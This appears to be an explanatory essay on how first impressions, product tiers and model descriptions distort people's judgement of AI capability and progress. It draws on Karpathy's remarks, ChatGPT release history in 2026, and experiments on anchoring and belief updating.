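# Judging AI progress: why a first experience with a system misleads, and how to correct for it

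## What a first try of an AI system shows, and how fast it goes out of date

People often judge artificial intelligence (AI) from one early trial of a chatbot, or from a video of somebody else's trial, and keep that judgement for months while developers replace the system behind it. They can end up underestimating or overestimating AI, and either mistake matters to anyone deciding what to hand over to such a system now or what to expect of it next year. Capability here means what a system can do on a stated task under stated conditions. Trajectory means the direction, speed and likely course of changes in capability over time.

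In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at the carmaker Tesla, gave two reasons why people disagree so sharply about AI. The first was that they had tried different versions at different times. Many had used the free version of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, at some point in the previous year, laughed at its mistakes and not revised their opinion since. The second was that they used AI for different kinds of work. Karpathy thought the most dramatic gains had come in programming, mathematics and research, so even somebody who paid $200 a month for the best models would notice less of the recent progress if they used them for search, advice or ordinary writing. Meanwhile, programmers who worked with coding agents (systems that write, run and correct code on their own), such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, had watched them finish jobs that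 would normally take days or weeks. The two groups could therefore disagree about AI even when each described its own experience accurately.

Karpathy gave a technical reason for this unevenness and a commercial one. Developers improve current models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and is adjusted towards whatever scored well. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* explains that this method works efficiently where a computer can do the scoring. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, but there is no such test for a letter of condolence. The commercial reason is that businesses pay more for technical work, so developers assign more people to it. Both reasons are an insider's interpretation, given without measurements, though the technical one follows fairly directly from how reinforcement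 learning works.

### A voice mode two years behind

Users can mistake an old model for a new one. In a weblog post quoting Karpathy, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than many people supposed. When asked for its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data stop, it gave April 2024. A model's statements about itself are weak evidence, but OpenAI's account agreed with this one. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s voice mode just got a major upgrade*, the company said that voice sessions on paid plans started with GPT-4o, at a time when text chat could already use GPT-5.1. So even paying subscribers got the older model when they talked to ChatGPT instead of typing. The viral videos Karpathy mentioned, in which voice mode stumbled over whether to walk or drive to a car wash, showed this older product.

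Willison's example stayed true for three months. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began to replace the voice model. The new one, described in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), handles the conversation itself and passes harder questions to GPT-5.5, then the company's latest frontier model (one of the most capable in existence). Free users get a smaller "mini" version. Willison (2026), in *Introducing GPT‑Live*, wrote that he had mostly stopped using voice because the old model was weak, but had now talked to the new one for a full hour while walking the dog. He also found a new fault: the model kept interrupting him to laugh at things he had not meant as jokes.

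By November, OpenAI claimed that nearly all voice users were on GPT-Live (McNeal, 2026, *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month*). The company planned to retire the two older modes on 11 December 2026, except for live video and screen sharing, which GPT-Live could not yet handle. Anyone who repeats Willison's April example as a fact about ChatGPT's voice mode today makes the mistake he was warning about.

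### How far behind the free version is

Complaints about tiers (the free, paid or limited-release versions of a product) predate this case. In December 2023, Willison (2023) quoted Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI and had asked audiences for a show of hands on which models they had used. Almost everybody had used the free ChatGPT, and almost nobody had used GPT-4, the stronger model. Mollick increasingly thought that OpenAI's decision to give away what he called the "bad" AI explained why a minority found the technology a huge deal and everyone else shrugged.

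A show of hands is rough evidence, and it can't establish whether the weaker model left people unimpressed, because people who already find AI exciting are also the most likely to pay for it. The split in access has lasted, though. New England Public Media's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026) cites the Bank of America Institute, which estimated from the bank's customer transactions that about 3% of US households paid for AI in February 2026. That figure excludes people whose employers or universities pay.

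That same month, Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company HyperWrite, wrote in a Fortune (2026) essay that the free version was "over a year behind" what paying users had. He compared judging AI by it to judging smartphones by a flip phone. Fast Company's *In defense of not paying for AI* (2026) called the claim "provably false" and argued that people can learn a lot about the state of AI without a subscription.

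We can check this for ChatGPT against the later record of releases. Three of the changes below come from OpenAI's *Model release notes* (2026), *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) and *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The other two come from NDTV's *OpenAI Gives ChatGPT A Smarter, Sharper Default Model, Free for Everyone* and, in Brazil, Exame's *ChatGPT fica melhor em ler fotos e comparar preços com GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026).

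| Date in 2026 | Free users | Paying users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March | GPT-5.4 mini, through a "Thinking" option | GPT-5.4 Thinking, with GPT-5.4 mini after they reach their limit | OpenAI |
| May | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5, since April | NDTV |
| August | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI |
| 7–8 October | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol, or GPT-6 Astra for the "Pro" reasoning option | OpenAI |
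| 23 November | No change announced | GPT-6.2 Sol | Exame |

Measured by model generation, free text chat ran weeks behind paid text chat, so "over a year" does not fit it from March onwards. But free users got a smaller model of the same generation. Luna was the smallest of the GPT-5.6 family (Engadget, *ChatGPT*, 2026). In August, OpenAI objected that The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* described free users as restricted to a weaker experience, and said Luna was a step up from the previous free default. The Decoder accepted this but kept its main point that free users had no access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models, and said the difference in quality was hard to miss in its own testing.

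The gap may be narrower on at least one kind of question, according to OpenAI's internal figures. On prompts from finance, medicine and law, answers with at least one factual error fell by about 62% for Luna and 68% for Sol, compared with GPT-5.5 Instant. That would leave Luna, the free model, at about 38% of GPT-5.5 Instant's error rate and Sol, the paid one, at about 32%, so Luna's rate would be only about a fifth higher than Sol's. Nobody outside the company had verified these figures when The Decoder reported them, and they don't cover the long technical jobs in which Karpathy saw the greatest progress.

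Shumer's phrase could also mean that the free model performs about as well as the best model of a year earlier. Release dates cannot show whether this is true, because a small new model may or may not match a large old one. Whether it does would also depend on the task.

The difference between tiers is larger outside the chat window, and much of it lies in the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. In September OpenAI began offering some of its Pro and Business subscribers "dots", agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, have their own cloud computer and keep working between conversations. A free user can't find out what such a system can do by prompting carefully in the chat window, because that trial, though it may be fair, tests a different system.

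Users may not know which model they have tried. In June, as New England Public Media reported, ChatGPT moved free users to a weaker model after ten messages in five hours, so someone could form a single impression from two models in one long session. OpenAI lifted that cap on text chats in August. In early December, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* still listed GPT-5.6 Luna as the free model, about eight weeks after the company's release notes had announced GPT-6 Luna for free users. The help page may be out of date, or the newer model may not have reached every account. Either way, the date and product name may not be enough to identify which model someone tested.

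### Errors about level, scope and trajectory

Suppose a woman watched one of the car-wash videos in the spring of 2026. If she still took it as a fair sample of ChatGPT's voice mode in the autumn, she made an error about the present level, because OpenAI had replaced the model. If she concluded that AI could not restructure a body of code, she made an error about scope, because she judged other tasks by this one. If she concluded that AI had stopped improving, she made an error about trajectory, because estimating the speed of progress requires at least two results from the same tasks at known dates.

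People can make any of these errors without making the others. A programmer may have up-to-date knowledge of what the newest coding agent can do and still misjudge its value to somebody who writes letters for a hospital. A sceptic may be right that today's system fails at his work but wrong to plan on it still failing in two years. Each error needs a different remedy. Trying the current system updates a person's view of what it can do, but only on the tasks they try. Trying a wider range of tasks fixes that, but measuring how fast AI is improving requires repeating those tasks on later systems.

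An outdated impression doesn't require a flaw in anyone's reasoning, because a person may simply not have seen newer evidence. When people do see it, they can misjudge it in ways that psychologists have studied in experiments. Anchoring is adjusting too little from a starting value or first impression. The primacy effect is the tendency to give early evidence more weight than later evidence of the same quality, and the recency effect is the opposite tendency.

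The words "of the same quality" matter a lot when the thing being judged keeps changing. Willison's conversations with GPT-Live in July are better evidence about the voice mode in July than his experience in April, so giving them more weight is not a bias. It would be a recency effect if he had nine good sessions with the same model, then a bad one, and forgot the nine good ones.

### What a year does to an impression

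A rough calculation shows how quickly an impression of an AI system can go out of date. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. If the horizon of the best models keeps doubling every *d* months (its doubling time), then after *m* months it has grown by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*).

With a doubling time of 4 months, a year-old impression is off by a factor of 8, because a year contains three doublings. With a doubling time of 7 months, a year contains about 1.7 doublings and the factor is about 3.3. Both rates are close to trends that METR, a research organisation that measures AI capability, and others have fitted to different periods.

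A horizon 8 times as long does not make a system 8 times as useful. Suppose the horizon rises from one hour to eight. The earlier system could probably already do most of a clerk's ten-minute tasks, so the clerk gains only some reliability. An engineer with a six-hour job gains much more, but the new system still fails half the time on eight-hour tasks, and someone has to check its work to find the failures. A horizon measured on programming tasks also doesn't carry over to other fields, because progress has been uneven.

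Over two years, the factors grow to 64 and about 11. The gap between the two estimates therefore widens from a factor of 2.4 after one year to a factor of 6 after two. So the older an impression is, the harder it is to correct by arithmetic, and the stronger the case for a new trial.

The formula should use the age of the model, not the time since the person tried it. Someone who first tried ChatGPT's voice mode in April 2026 was using a model whose training data had ended two years earlier.

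Progress on particular tasks is also less smooth than a doubling time suggests. Between 7 October and 23 November 2026, OpenAI moved paid chat from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2. Exame reported that on the company's internal tests, the score for understanding images rose from 47.4% to 71.7%, and the score for online search from 54.4% to 64.5%. These are OpenAI's own comparisons and may not hold for any given photograph or search. If they are roughly right, a subscriber who gave up in October on asking about photographs of product labels had reason to try again within seven weeks, and somewhat less reason if the trouble was with search.

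### When the first try impresses

A good first experience can mislead as badly as a poor one. In a talk reported by Electrek (2025), Karpathy said that in 2013 a friend at Google's self-driving project (now Waymo) took him for a drive of about 30 minutes on highways and streets around Palo Alto. The car needed no intervention, and Karpathy concluded that self-driving was imminent. Twelve years later, people were still working on the problem, and he had spent five of those years working on it himself.

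He was right about how the car performed on that route, but he misjudged how the technology would progress because he overestimated how much a flawless half-hour can show. If a car needs help at random moments at a constant average rate, 30 minutes without an intervention rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 6 an hour. A car that needs help every 15 minutes on average would still have about a 14% chance of completing the same drive without any. The drive therefore showed very little about whether the car could run for thousands of hours without a serious mistake, as a product would have to.

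The programmers in Karpathy's account of 2026 are at risk of the same error. An agent that restructures a code base in an hour has shown that it can do that job, which is a real finding about capability that a user of free chat may well have missed. But one success doesn't show how often the agent would fail on the next hundred code bases, or whether it would do as well in a field where no test reveals failures.

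## Checking whether a first impression still shapes your view

Stories like Karpathy's drive around Palo Alto can't show how much a first impression distorts later judgement, because people with different first impressions usually go on to see different evidence too. In an experiment, researchers can give everyone the same system and the same results, and vary only what each group sees or hears first. If the groups still disagree at the end by more than chance would explain, what they saw or heard first caused the difference.

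### The same errors, early or late

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, asked people to review an AI system that named insects, spiders and similar animals in photographs. They recruited 116 participants and analysed the results of 111. The system was simulated, and an entomologist on the team supplied 40 photographs, each with a label and with highlighting over the parts that supposedly led to the label. The labels were right for 19 photographs (47.5%) and wrong for 21. Everyone saw the same 40, but some saw all the correct labels first and others saw all the errors first. After every five images, participants rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7, giving eight ratings over about 20 minutes.

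Among the 55 participants who had taken at least a year of university entomology courses, those who saw the correct labels first started with high trust and lowered it as the errors appeared. Those who saw the errors first started with low trust and raised it only slightly, even though the last 19 labels were all correct. For the 56 novices, mostly computing students, the order made no significant difference. They trusted the system throughout and overestimated its accuracy.

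The trained participants' comments fit these curves. Of the 28 who saw the correct labels first, 21 wrote that their trust had fallen. Of the 27 who saw the errors first, only 8 reported a slight rise. Another 11 said they had not trusted the system at all, and 5 said their trust had fallen, although the system had become more accurate. One participant noticed that the accuracy "got much better towards the end", but still distrusted the system because its earlier mistakes were "too scandalous".

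Distrust was reasonable, since the system got more than half of its labels wrong. The order in which people saw the errors may also have changed their verdicts, but one of the reported results is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Averaged over all eight ratings, trained participants who saw the errors first had less trust than every other group. An unbiased observer who reported the exact share of correct labels so far at each rating would also show a large difference in that average. Her eight reports would average about 80% if the correct labels came first and about 17% if the errors did, even though she would finish at 47.5% both times.

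Two other results are better evidence. The perfect tally would rise almost as much when the errors came first as it would fall when the correct labels came first, but the trained participants' trust rose much less than it fell. After all 40 images, trained participants who had seen the errors first also gave significantly lower estimates of the system's overall accuracy than those who had seen the correct labels first. On a closing questionnaire about trust, however, the difference between the two orders was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055, just above the usual threshold of 0.05).

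The errors-first group also resembles somebody who tried a poor chatbot one year and a good one the next. If the 40 labels had come in random order, the chance of all 21 errors coming first would be about 1 in 131 billion. An attentive participant therefore had good reason to suspect that something had changed halfway through, and to judge the system's current accuracy mainly by the later labels. Few participants did this, but nobody had told them of a change. Someone who knows that a developer has replaced a model has a much clearer reason to start afresh.

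The novices probably escaped the bad first impression because they could not see the errors. Nourani and colleagues suggest that novices who could judge the mistakes might react as the trained participants did. In that case, the same person could misjudge a system in both directions. A lawyer who asks a chatbot about leases will spot a wrong answer and may hold it against the system for a long time. When she asks about her boiler, she may miss a wrong answer and come away trusting the system too much.

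### Early weaknesses and early strengths

Nourani, Roy and colleagues used a working AI tool instead of a simulation in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (2021). The tool searched cooking videos for combinations of an action, an object and a place, such as washing a carrot in a sink. Students had to decide whether kitchen staff in 30 videos were following nine rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Four rules depended on things the model recognised reliably, and four on things it missed or confused. The ninth was an attention check, which 110 of the 116 students recruited passed.

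Students first saw either rules that exposed the tool's strengths or rules that exposed its weaknesses. Those who began with the weaknesses later underestimated how accurately the tool detected the things it was good at, and were less confident in their estimates. Those who began with the strengths judged those strengths more accurately but got more of the rules wrong. The researchers attributed these errors to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. That is a plausible inference from the wrong answers and these students' greater use of the tool's explanations, but the study did not directly count how often people accepted a false result.

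Compared with an early success, an early disappointment made people more careful but less fair to the tool, so neither order was better on both counts. The effects were modest. Order accounted for roughly 6% of the variation in wrong answers and about the same share of the variation in estimates of the tool's strengths. It made no significant difference to estimates of the weaknesses. The researchers suspect that many students never noticed some of those weaknesses, because finding a video that the tool had wrongly left out meant looking through the longer list of non-matches.

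Half of the students also saw explanations of the tool's answers, which showed the stretches of video it had relied on, what it had detected there and its level of confidence. The explanations made no significant difference to the number of wrong answers or to the estimates of the tool's strengths, so there was no clear sign that they corrected a misleading start. When asked to predict how the tool would classify 12 new images, students were right about 60% of the time with or without explanations, compared with 50% for guessing. Those who had seen explanations were more confident in their predictions.

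Nourani and colleagues summarise a similar finding about early errors from an experiment by Antino Kim and colleagues. Errors at the start lowered people's reliance on an algorithm, while later errors lowered it only temporarily.

*On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2022) is a longer report of the kitchen experiment with the same data, so it shouldn't be counted as separate evidence. It adds a model of how experience accumulates. In the model, long-held beliefs and recent sessions both affect how a person uses a system today, and today's session then affects the next one. If the model is right, a bad start could lead someone to use a system in ways that give it fewer chances to do well.

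In *User Profiling in Human-AI Design* (2024), Nourani, Hashky and Ragan reported a larger experiment with the same video tool. All participants saw explanations, and the researchers analysed 376 of the 471 completed sessions. Before the task, participants answered five questionnaires about their knowledge of AI, their anxiety and attitudes towards it, and their personality. The researchers used the answers to group people with similar profiles, and found that different groups could respond differently to the same good or bad start. This rules out a simple correction, such as adding a fixed amount to every judgement that began with a failure. The sample was narrow, since more than 97% of those who completed the study were between 18 and 34 and most came through one university.

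### What people hear before they start

Most people hear something about an AI system before they use it, perhaps from an advertisement or a colleague. Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, tested whether such a description alone affects people's judgment. Participants judged a simulated training system that gave feedback on job interviews. Some read beforehand that it ran on a basic AI model, and others that it ran on a more advanced one. Those who expected the advanced model agreed more with the system's output, rated it more favourably and were more willing to use what it produced.

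That leaves open whether the effect lasts once people do real work with a model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (July 2026), Morabito, McDonald and colleagues reported an experiment with 162 people in the United States and six language models of the kind behind chatbots. Three came from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5) and three from Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4). Participants read a page that introduced their model by name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third read an accurate page, another third read about a stronger model from the same company, and the rest read about a weaker one. Someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5, or the reverse.

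Each person then did three tasks with the model, spending at least five minutes on each. They tried to reproduce a target picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and invented funny phrases to fit sets of letters. Before and after the session they rated the model's usefulness and ease of use on one scale and its intelligence on another.

| What the page described | Usefulness and ease before use (1–5) | Intelligence before use (1–7) | Change after use |
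|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger model (oversold) | 4.21 | 5.46 | Down |
| The real model (matched) | 4.05 | 5.33 | Slightly down |
| A weaker model (undersold) | 3.96 | 4.79 | Up |

The oversold and undersold groups differed significantly on both scales before use. For intelligence, most of the gap came from underselling. People who read the accurate page rated the model 0.54 points higher than the undersold group did and only 0.13 points lower than the oversold group did, and the smaller difference could easily be due to chance.

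The paper is inconsistent about when participants gave these first ratings. Its account of the procedure places the questionnaires before the description page, but its results treat the answers as an effect of the page. If participants really answered first, the page can't have caused the differences. Loose wording is the more likely explanation, because the analysis makes sense only if people read the page first, and random assignment alone would rarely produce a gap in intelligence ratings as large as the one between the oversold and undersold groups (p = 0.0009). Still, the paper should state the order clearly.

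Morabito and colleagues report that the gap had narrowed but not closed after the three tasks. Participants whose model had been undersold thought better of it than before, and those whose model had been oversold thought worse of it. The correction was larger when the description was further from the truth. The researchers plot the changes but report neither the three groups' average ratings after use nor a test of the remaining difference, so its size is unknown.

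The design does make a remaining gap more striking. A model has to be fairly good to be undersold and fairly weak to be oversold, so two-thirds of the undersold group were using the strongest model in their family, and two-thirds of the oversold group were using the weakest. If final ratings had depended only on the quality of the models, the undersold group's should have been higher.

The description also affected how people worked, mainly on the letter game. Oversold participants sent more and shorter messages, as if asking again until the model did better. Undersold participants sent fewer, longer messages and built more on what the model had suggested. The phrases they submitted were also further from the model's wording.

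None of this changed the quality of the results. GPT-5 scored everyone's finished work, and people with a stronger model got higher scores whatever the page had said, except in the picture task, where the same image generator drew every picture. A person who believed she had a weak model but actually had a strong one produced strong work with it, though at the start she still rated it lower than she would have with an accurate description.

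Morabito and colleagues then looked for what explained the changes in people's ratings. Scores for the finished work explained almost nothing. Their standardised coefficients, which run roughly from –1 to 1 here, were –0.01 for usefulness and 0.11 for intelligence, and neither differed significantly from zero. Whether the model had met people's expectations explained much more, with coefficients of 0.47 for usefulness and 0.50 for intelligence. So did the change in people's confidence that they could do the tasks with the model, at 0.47 and 0.36. The researchers conclude that users were rating their experience against their expectations, not the quality of the output.

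That conclusion is probably too strong. The quality scores were noisy, and noise in a measurement weakens its correlation with anything else. When human raters scored a sample of the work, they agreed only weakly with one another (a correlation of about 0.3) and about as weakly with GPT-5. Agreement was lowest on the letter game, where people's sense of humour differs. The scores were good enough to separate strong models from weak ones on average, but they may have been too rough to show whether a better result improved an individual participant's opinion. People who said a model had exceeded their expectations went on to rate it more highly, which is unsurprising because both answers reflect their feelings about the same session.

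It is safer to treat people's ratings as poor evidence of quality when they know, or think they know, which model they are using. If an organisation's managers oversell a new tool to get staff to try it, a staff survey about the tool will partly measure disappointment. Hiding the model's name from whoever scores the output avoids some of this problem. Neither frequent use of chatbots nor comfort with AI significantly changed the effect of the description, although 162 people are too few to rule out a small difference.

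### From one session to a year

Each of these experiments took place within a single session. The insect classifier and the interview trainer were simulations, and the video tool did one narrow job. Morabito and colleagues used real language models, but the newest, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, dated from 2025, and GPT-3.5 was far older. The three tasks always came in the same order, so the stronger effects on the letter game could come from its open-endedness or from its place at the end.

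None of the researchers gave people a first impression, waited a year while developers improved the system, and then measured how much of the impression remained. The effect could be weaker after a year than it was in the laboratory. People forget details, read news about new models and hear from friends who use them, and a new product name may be enough to make them reconsider.

The effect of a first impression could also be stronger outside an experiment, because participants in an experiment have to carry on. The people who thought they had a weak model worked with it for at least fifteen minutes, and that work raised their opinion of it. Someone who closes a chatbot after one bad answer gets no later evidence to correct the first impression, and neither does a buyer who is so impressed by a demonstration that he signs the contract without running his own trial.

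### Four things to write down

A reader can find out which situation she is in by writing down when she formed her view, which version of the system she used, what tasks she used it for, and what she had heard about the system beforehand. The table gives two invented examples, one of a view that may underrate the system and one of a view that may overrate it.

| | Letting agent: "ChatGPT gets the law wrong" | Operations manager: "This agent can run our invoicing" |
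|---|---|---|
| When | One evening in May 2026 | A sales meeting in September 2026 |
| Version | Free chat, with GPT-5.5 Instant as the default | The supplier's demonstration, model unknown |
| Tasks | Three questions about tenants' deposits | Twelve invoices that the supplier had picked |
| Heard beforehand | A news story about made-up court cases | "Does the work of five people" |

The letting agent's first two entries show that her view is out of date, because OpenAI has since replaced the free model. The third shows that she has evidence only about deposits, so she can't yet say whether ChatGPT would help her write adverts for flats. The fourth suggests she may have gone looking for mistakes. ChatGPT may still get the law wrong, but she would need to ask it again to know.

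If she has used ChatGPT since, she should add each later occasion to the list with the same four details. If she can't remember a detail, particularly the version, she should write "don't know" rather than guess. She should then read the list from newest to oldest. If she judges ChatGPT more favorably in that order, the evening in May is probably counting for more than it should.

Before she tries again, she should also write down what a good answer would have to contain. Otherwise her low expectations could make a mediocre answer look impressive, just as the operations manager's high expectations could make a decent result look like a failure. None of the experiments tested whether keeping such a record reduces the influence of a first impression, and the students in the kitchen experiment did no better when they could see explanations. She can use the record to decide whether a new trial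 is due, but it can't replace the trial.

The operations manager doesn't know which model processed the twelve invoices, whether his company would be buying the same one, or how many other invoices the supplier tried first. He can ask the supplier, and then ask to run the agent on a batch of last month's invoices that his own staff have chosen.

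## Deciding how far a new result should change your view

Suppose that in the spring a payroll clerk asks a chatbot ten questions about holiday pay, and it gets three right. In the autumn she asks ten more, about equally hard, and it gets eight right. She might believe that it is right 80% of the time, based on the latest ten questions, or 55%, based on all twenty. Either could be reasonable, depending mostly on whether she used the same system both times.

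### From tries to an estimate

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a belief given new evidence. Each possible explanation becomes more or less credible according to how well it predicted what happened. For a success rate, statisticians often apply the rule through the Beta-binomial model, which treats a person's starting opinion as a number of imagined tries, or pseudocounts. If she starts with *a* imagined successes and *b* imagined failures, then sees *s* successes in *n* real tries, her new estimate is (*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

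The clerk had no opinion before the spring, so she starts with one imagined success and one imagined failure. Statisticians call this a uniform prior, because it treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After three successes in ten tries, her estimate is 4/12, or 33%. Her autumn estimate depends on how she counts the spring tries.

| Treatment of the ten spring tries | Calculation | Autumn estimate |
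|---|---|---|
| Count them in full, assuming the system is unchanged | (1 + 3 + 8) / (2 + 10 + 10) | 55% |
| Count each as a fifth of a try, because the developer has replaced the system | (1 + 0.6 + 8) / (2 + 2 + 10) | 69% |
| Ignore them | (1 + 8) / (2 + 10) | 75% |
| Count them in full, but make only half the revision from 33% to 55% | 33% + half of 21 points | 44% |

The estimates of 55%, 69% and 75% are all correct given their assumptions. The 44% estimate is too low even if nothing has changed, because the clerk accepted the evidence but used only half of it.

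Counting each old try as a fifth is a judgement made outside the model. It rests on the view that the new system probably shares some of the old one's strengths and weaknesses, perhaps because the same company trained it on similar material. Someone who thought the two systems had more in common might count each old try as half, which would give an estimate of 62%. The choice matters less as the new system is tested more. If the clerk asked 40 questions in the autumn and the chatbot got 32 right, her estimate would be 69% with the spring tries counted in full and 79% without them, a gap of about 9 points instead of 20.

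All these estimates are also rough. If the system hasn't changed, after 20 tries there is a 95% chance that the true rate is between 34% and 74%. If the clerk counts each old try as a fifth of a try, the range is 43% to 89%. So she can be fairly confident that the chatbot has become useful for a first draft and that she still has to check its answers.

In the model, each new result moves the estimate towards 100% for a success or 0% for a failure. The size of the move is the remaining distance divided by the new total of tries, real and imagined. The first correct answer of the autumn takes the clerk from 33% to 38%. A colleague who was also at 33%, but after 100 tries with the same system, would move by less than one percentage point. Slow revision is therefore right only for somebody with a lot of relevant evidence.

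### How far people move in experiments

Psychologists call it conservatism when people change a belief in the right direction but by less than the evidence warrants. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured it in 240 American adults who worked with what appeared to be a single AI assistant. The participants looked for grammatical errors, planned a day's travel and answered questions about pictures, in random order. The researchers had written the assistant's answers in advance, so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. In each of the ten trials per task, participants either answered themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to get the next one right.

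To calculate what a Bayesian would have done, the researchers needed to know how firmly each person held her initial opinion. They asked what she would believe if the assistant's next answer was correct, and what she would believe if it was wrong. Someone who starts at 60% and says she would go up to 64% or down to 54% is reasoning as if she had already seen nine tries, because success or failure on a tenth would then produce estimates 10 points apart.

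Participants changed their views in the right direction, but only about half as far as their own earlier answers implied under the model. The ratio of actual to implied change was 0.52 when the researchers kept only answers that passed their strictest consistency checks, and between 0.47 and 0.49 under looser rules.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The strictest checks left only 3,430 updates out of 7,200 trials, so many people's hypothetical answers did not fit the model well. Participants may also have exaggerated how much one answer would affect them, which alone would make their later revisions look too small. The analysis also removed each person's average change within a task, so the ratio describes how differently people reacted to right and wrong answers. Applying it to the clerk's ten questions as a block, as the 44% in the table does, extrapolates beyond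 the data.

Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. Participants who rated the assistant 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Temperament explains part of this, since people who were more trusting of automation started every task with higher expectations. But when Biswas and colleagues left participants' stated beliefs out of the analysis, the assistant's actual accuracy in one task also predicted participants' initial ratings in the next. Temperament can't explain that result, because the tasks came in random order.

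The researchers' view that any carry-over is irrational, because the tasks were unrelated, seems too strict. Participants knew they were using the same assistant, and a system that does well at one task may well be better than average at another. But the carry-over misled them here because the assistant's accuracy varied so much between tasks. A participant who had just seen it get nine out of ten pictures right would next see it get either three or six out of ten answers right. These beliefs also affected behaviour, as people who thought the assistant was more accurate let it answer more often.

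Slow revision can also preserve an overestimate. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, followed people's opinions over a longer series, giving 203 online workers 16 sets of 12 trivia questions in four rounds. Each round covered art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After every set, participants estimated their own score and that of either an AI system or another person. Two-thirds of them then saw the real scores and could earn a bonus for accurately estimating the other's performance. The researchers had picked AI systems and people with roughly equal accuracy on each topic.

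Participants who never saw the real scores expected an AI system to beat them by 3 points out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8. Those who did see the scores adjusted quickly over the first four to six sets and only slowly afterwards. Steps in the Beta-binomial model also shrink as evidence accumulates, so the slowing is not a sign of bias. The final ratings were biased, however. After all 16 sets, participants still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate humans. For the less accurate systems, the difference was about 0.2 points. By the last set, participants had seen results for 180 questions, so a starting opinion worth ten tries should have made up only about 5% of their estimate.

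Kelly and colleagues then analysed the estimates with item response theory, which designers of school tests use to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its basic form, the expected score depends on ability minus difficulty. They used it to infer from participants' estimates how much ability participants credited the AI with on each topic. Participants formed separate opinions about separate topics, but they expected an AI system's abilities to rise and fall together much more than another person's. In reality, abilities on different topics were linked about as strongly in AI systems as in people.

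Participants at first overestimated the less accurate AI systems on some topics and underestimated them on mathematics and video games. After the first round they lowered their estimates for all four topics by similar amounts, so a correction that was justified for some topics made their estimates less accurate for the others. The clerk should therefore keep a separate tally for each kind of question, because eight correct answers about holiday pay are weak evidence that the system will be right about pension contributions.

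### Noticing that the system has changed

If the clerk doesn't know whether the developer has replaced the chatbot, she might try to tell from its answers. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested whether people can do this. They asked 252 participants to identify people in photographs from the American Civil War by searching a database with facial-recognition software. For each participant's eight searches, the software randomly used either a 2017 Microsoft model or its 2021 successor each time. After every search but the first, participants judged whether the model was the same as in the previous search.

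The old model returned 378 results on average and the new one 20, and the new model placed correct matches much higher in its list. Yet participants were right only 48.87% of the time about whether the model had changed. They said it had changed 57% of the time when it had and 62% of the time when it hadn't. They leaned towards seeing a change either way, so their answers carried almost no information about the model.

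But participants did notice better results. Without knowing which model was which, they rated the new one's accuracy at 34 on average and the old one's at 18, on a scale from –100 to 100. They also found slightly more of the correct matches with the new model. But they couldn't work out why one search had gone better than another. Nearly every search started from a different photograph, so a poor list of results could mean a worse model or just a harder face. The clerk has the same problem if she asks different questions each time.

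Telling people about a new model lets them know that their old evidence has lost some of its value, but they still have to find out which tasks the new model does better. In a second study, Mohanty and colleagues asked ten regular users of a Civil War photo site to compare the two models for two weeks, using a button that switched between them. Seven generally favoured the new one. But across 100 photographs, users preferred the new model for 54, the old one for 27 and both together for 19, and one user found a match with the old model that the new one had missed. Some also misunderstood how the models differed. One thought the old model was slower, although both retrieved results equally fast.

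The clerk's figures are some evidence that the system changed, because a system with a constant success rate would rarely get three out of ten right and then eight out of ten. If every rate was equally likely beforehand, these results are about 5.4 times as likely when the spring and autumn rates are unrelated as when they are the same. How far this should move her depends on how likely a replacement already was. If she thought there was a 10% chance that the developer had replaced the system, she should now put it at about 37%, and her estimate of the current success rate, averaged over both possibilities, should be 62%. If she started from 50%, the chance rises to 84% and the estimate to 72%. She may not need this calculation if the release notes show whether the system was replaced.

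*Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) reports that people tend to neglect this kind of background information. In the experiments, participants watched a computer draw coloured balls from an urn with mostly red balls. Before any given draw, the computer could switch permanently to an urn with mostly blue balls, and participants had to judge whether it had. They knew how different the urns were and how likely a switch was, so the researchers could work out the correct answer.

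Two cases show how much those facts matter. Suppose the first urn is 60% red, the second is 60% blue, and the chance of a switch before each draw is 2%. If the first ball is blue, the chance that the computer has switched rises from 2% to 3%. Now suppose the urns are 90% red and 90% blue, and the chance of a switch is 10%. A blue first ball then raises the chance that the computer has switched from 10% to 50%. Somebody who answers "20%" in both cases has overreacted in the first and underreacted in the second.

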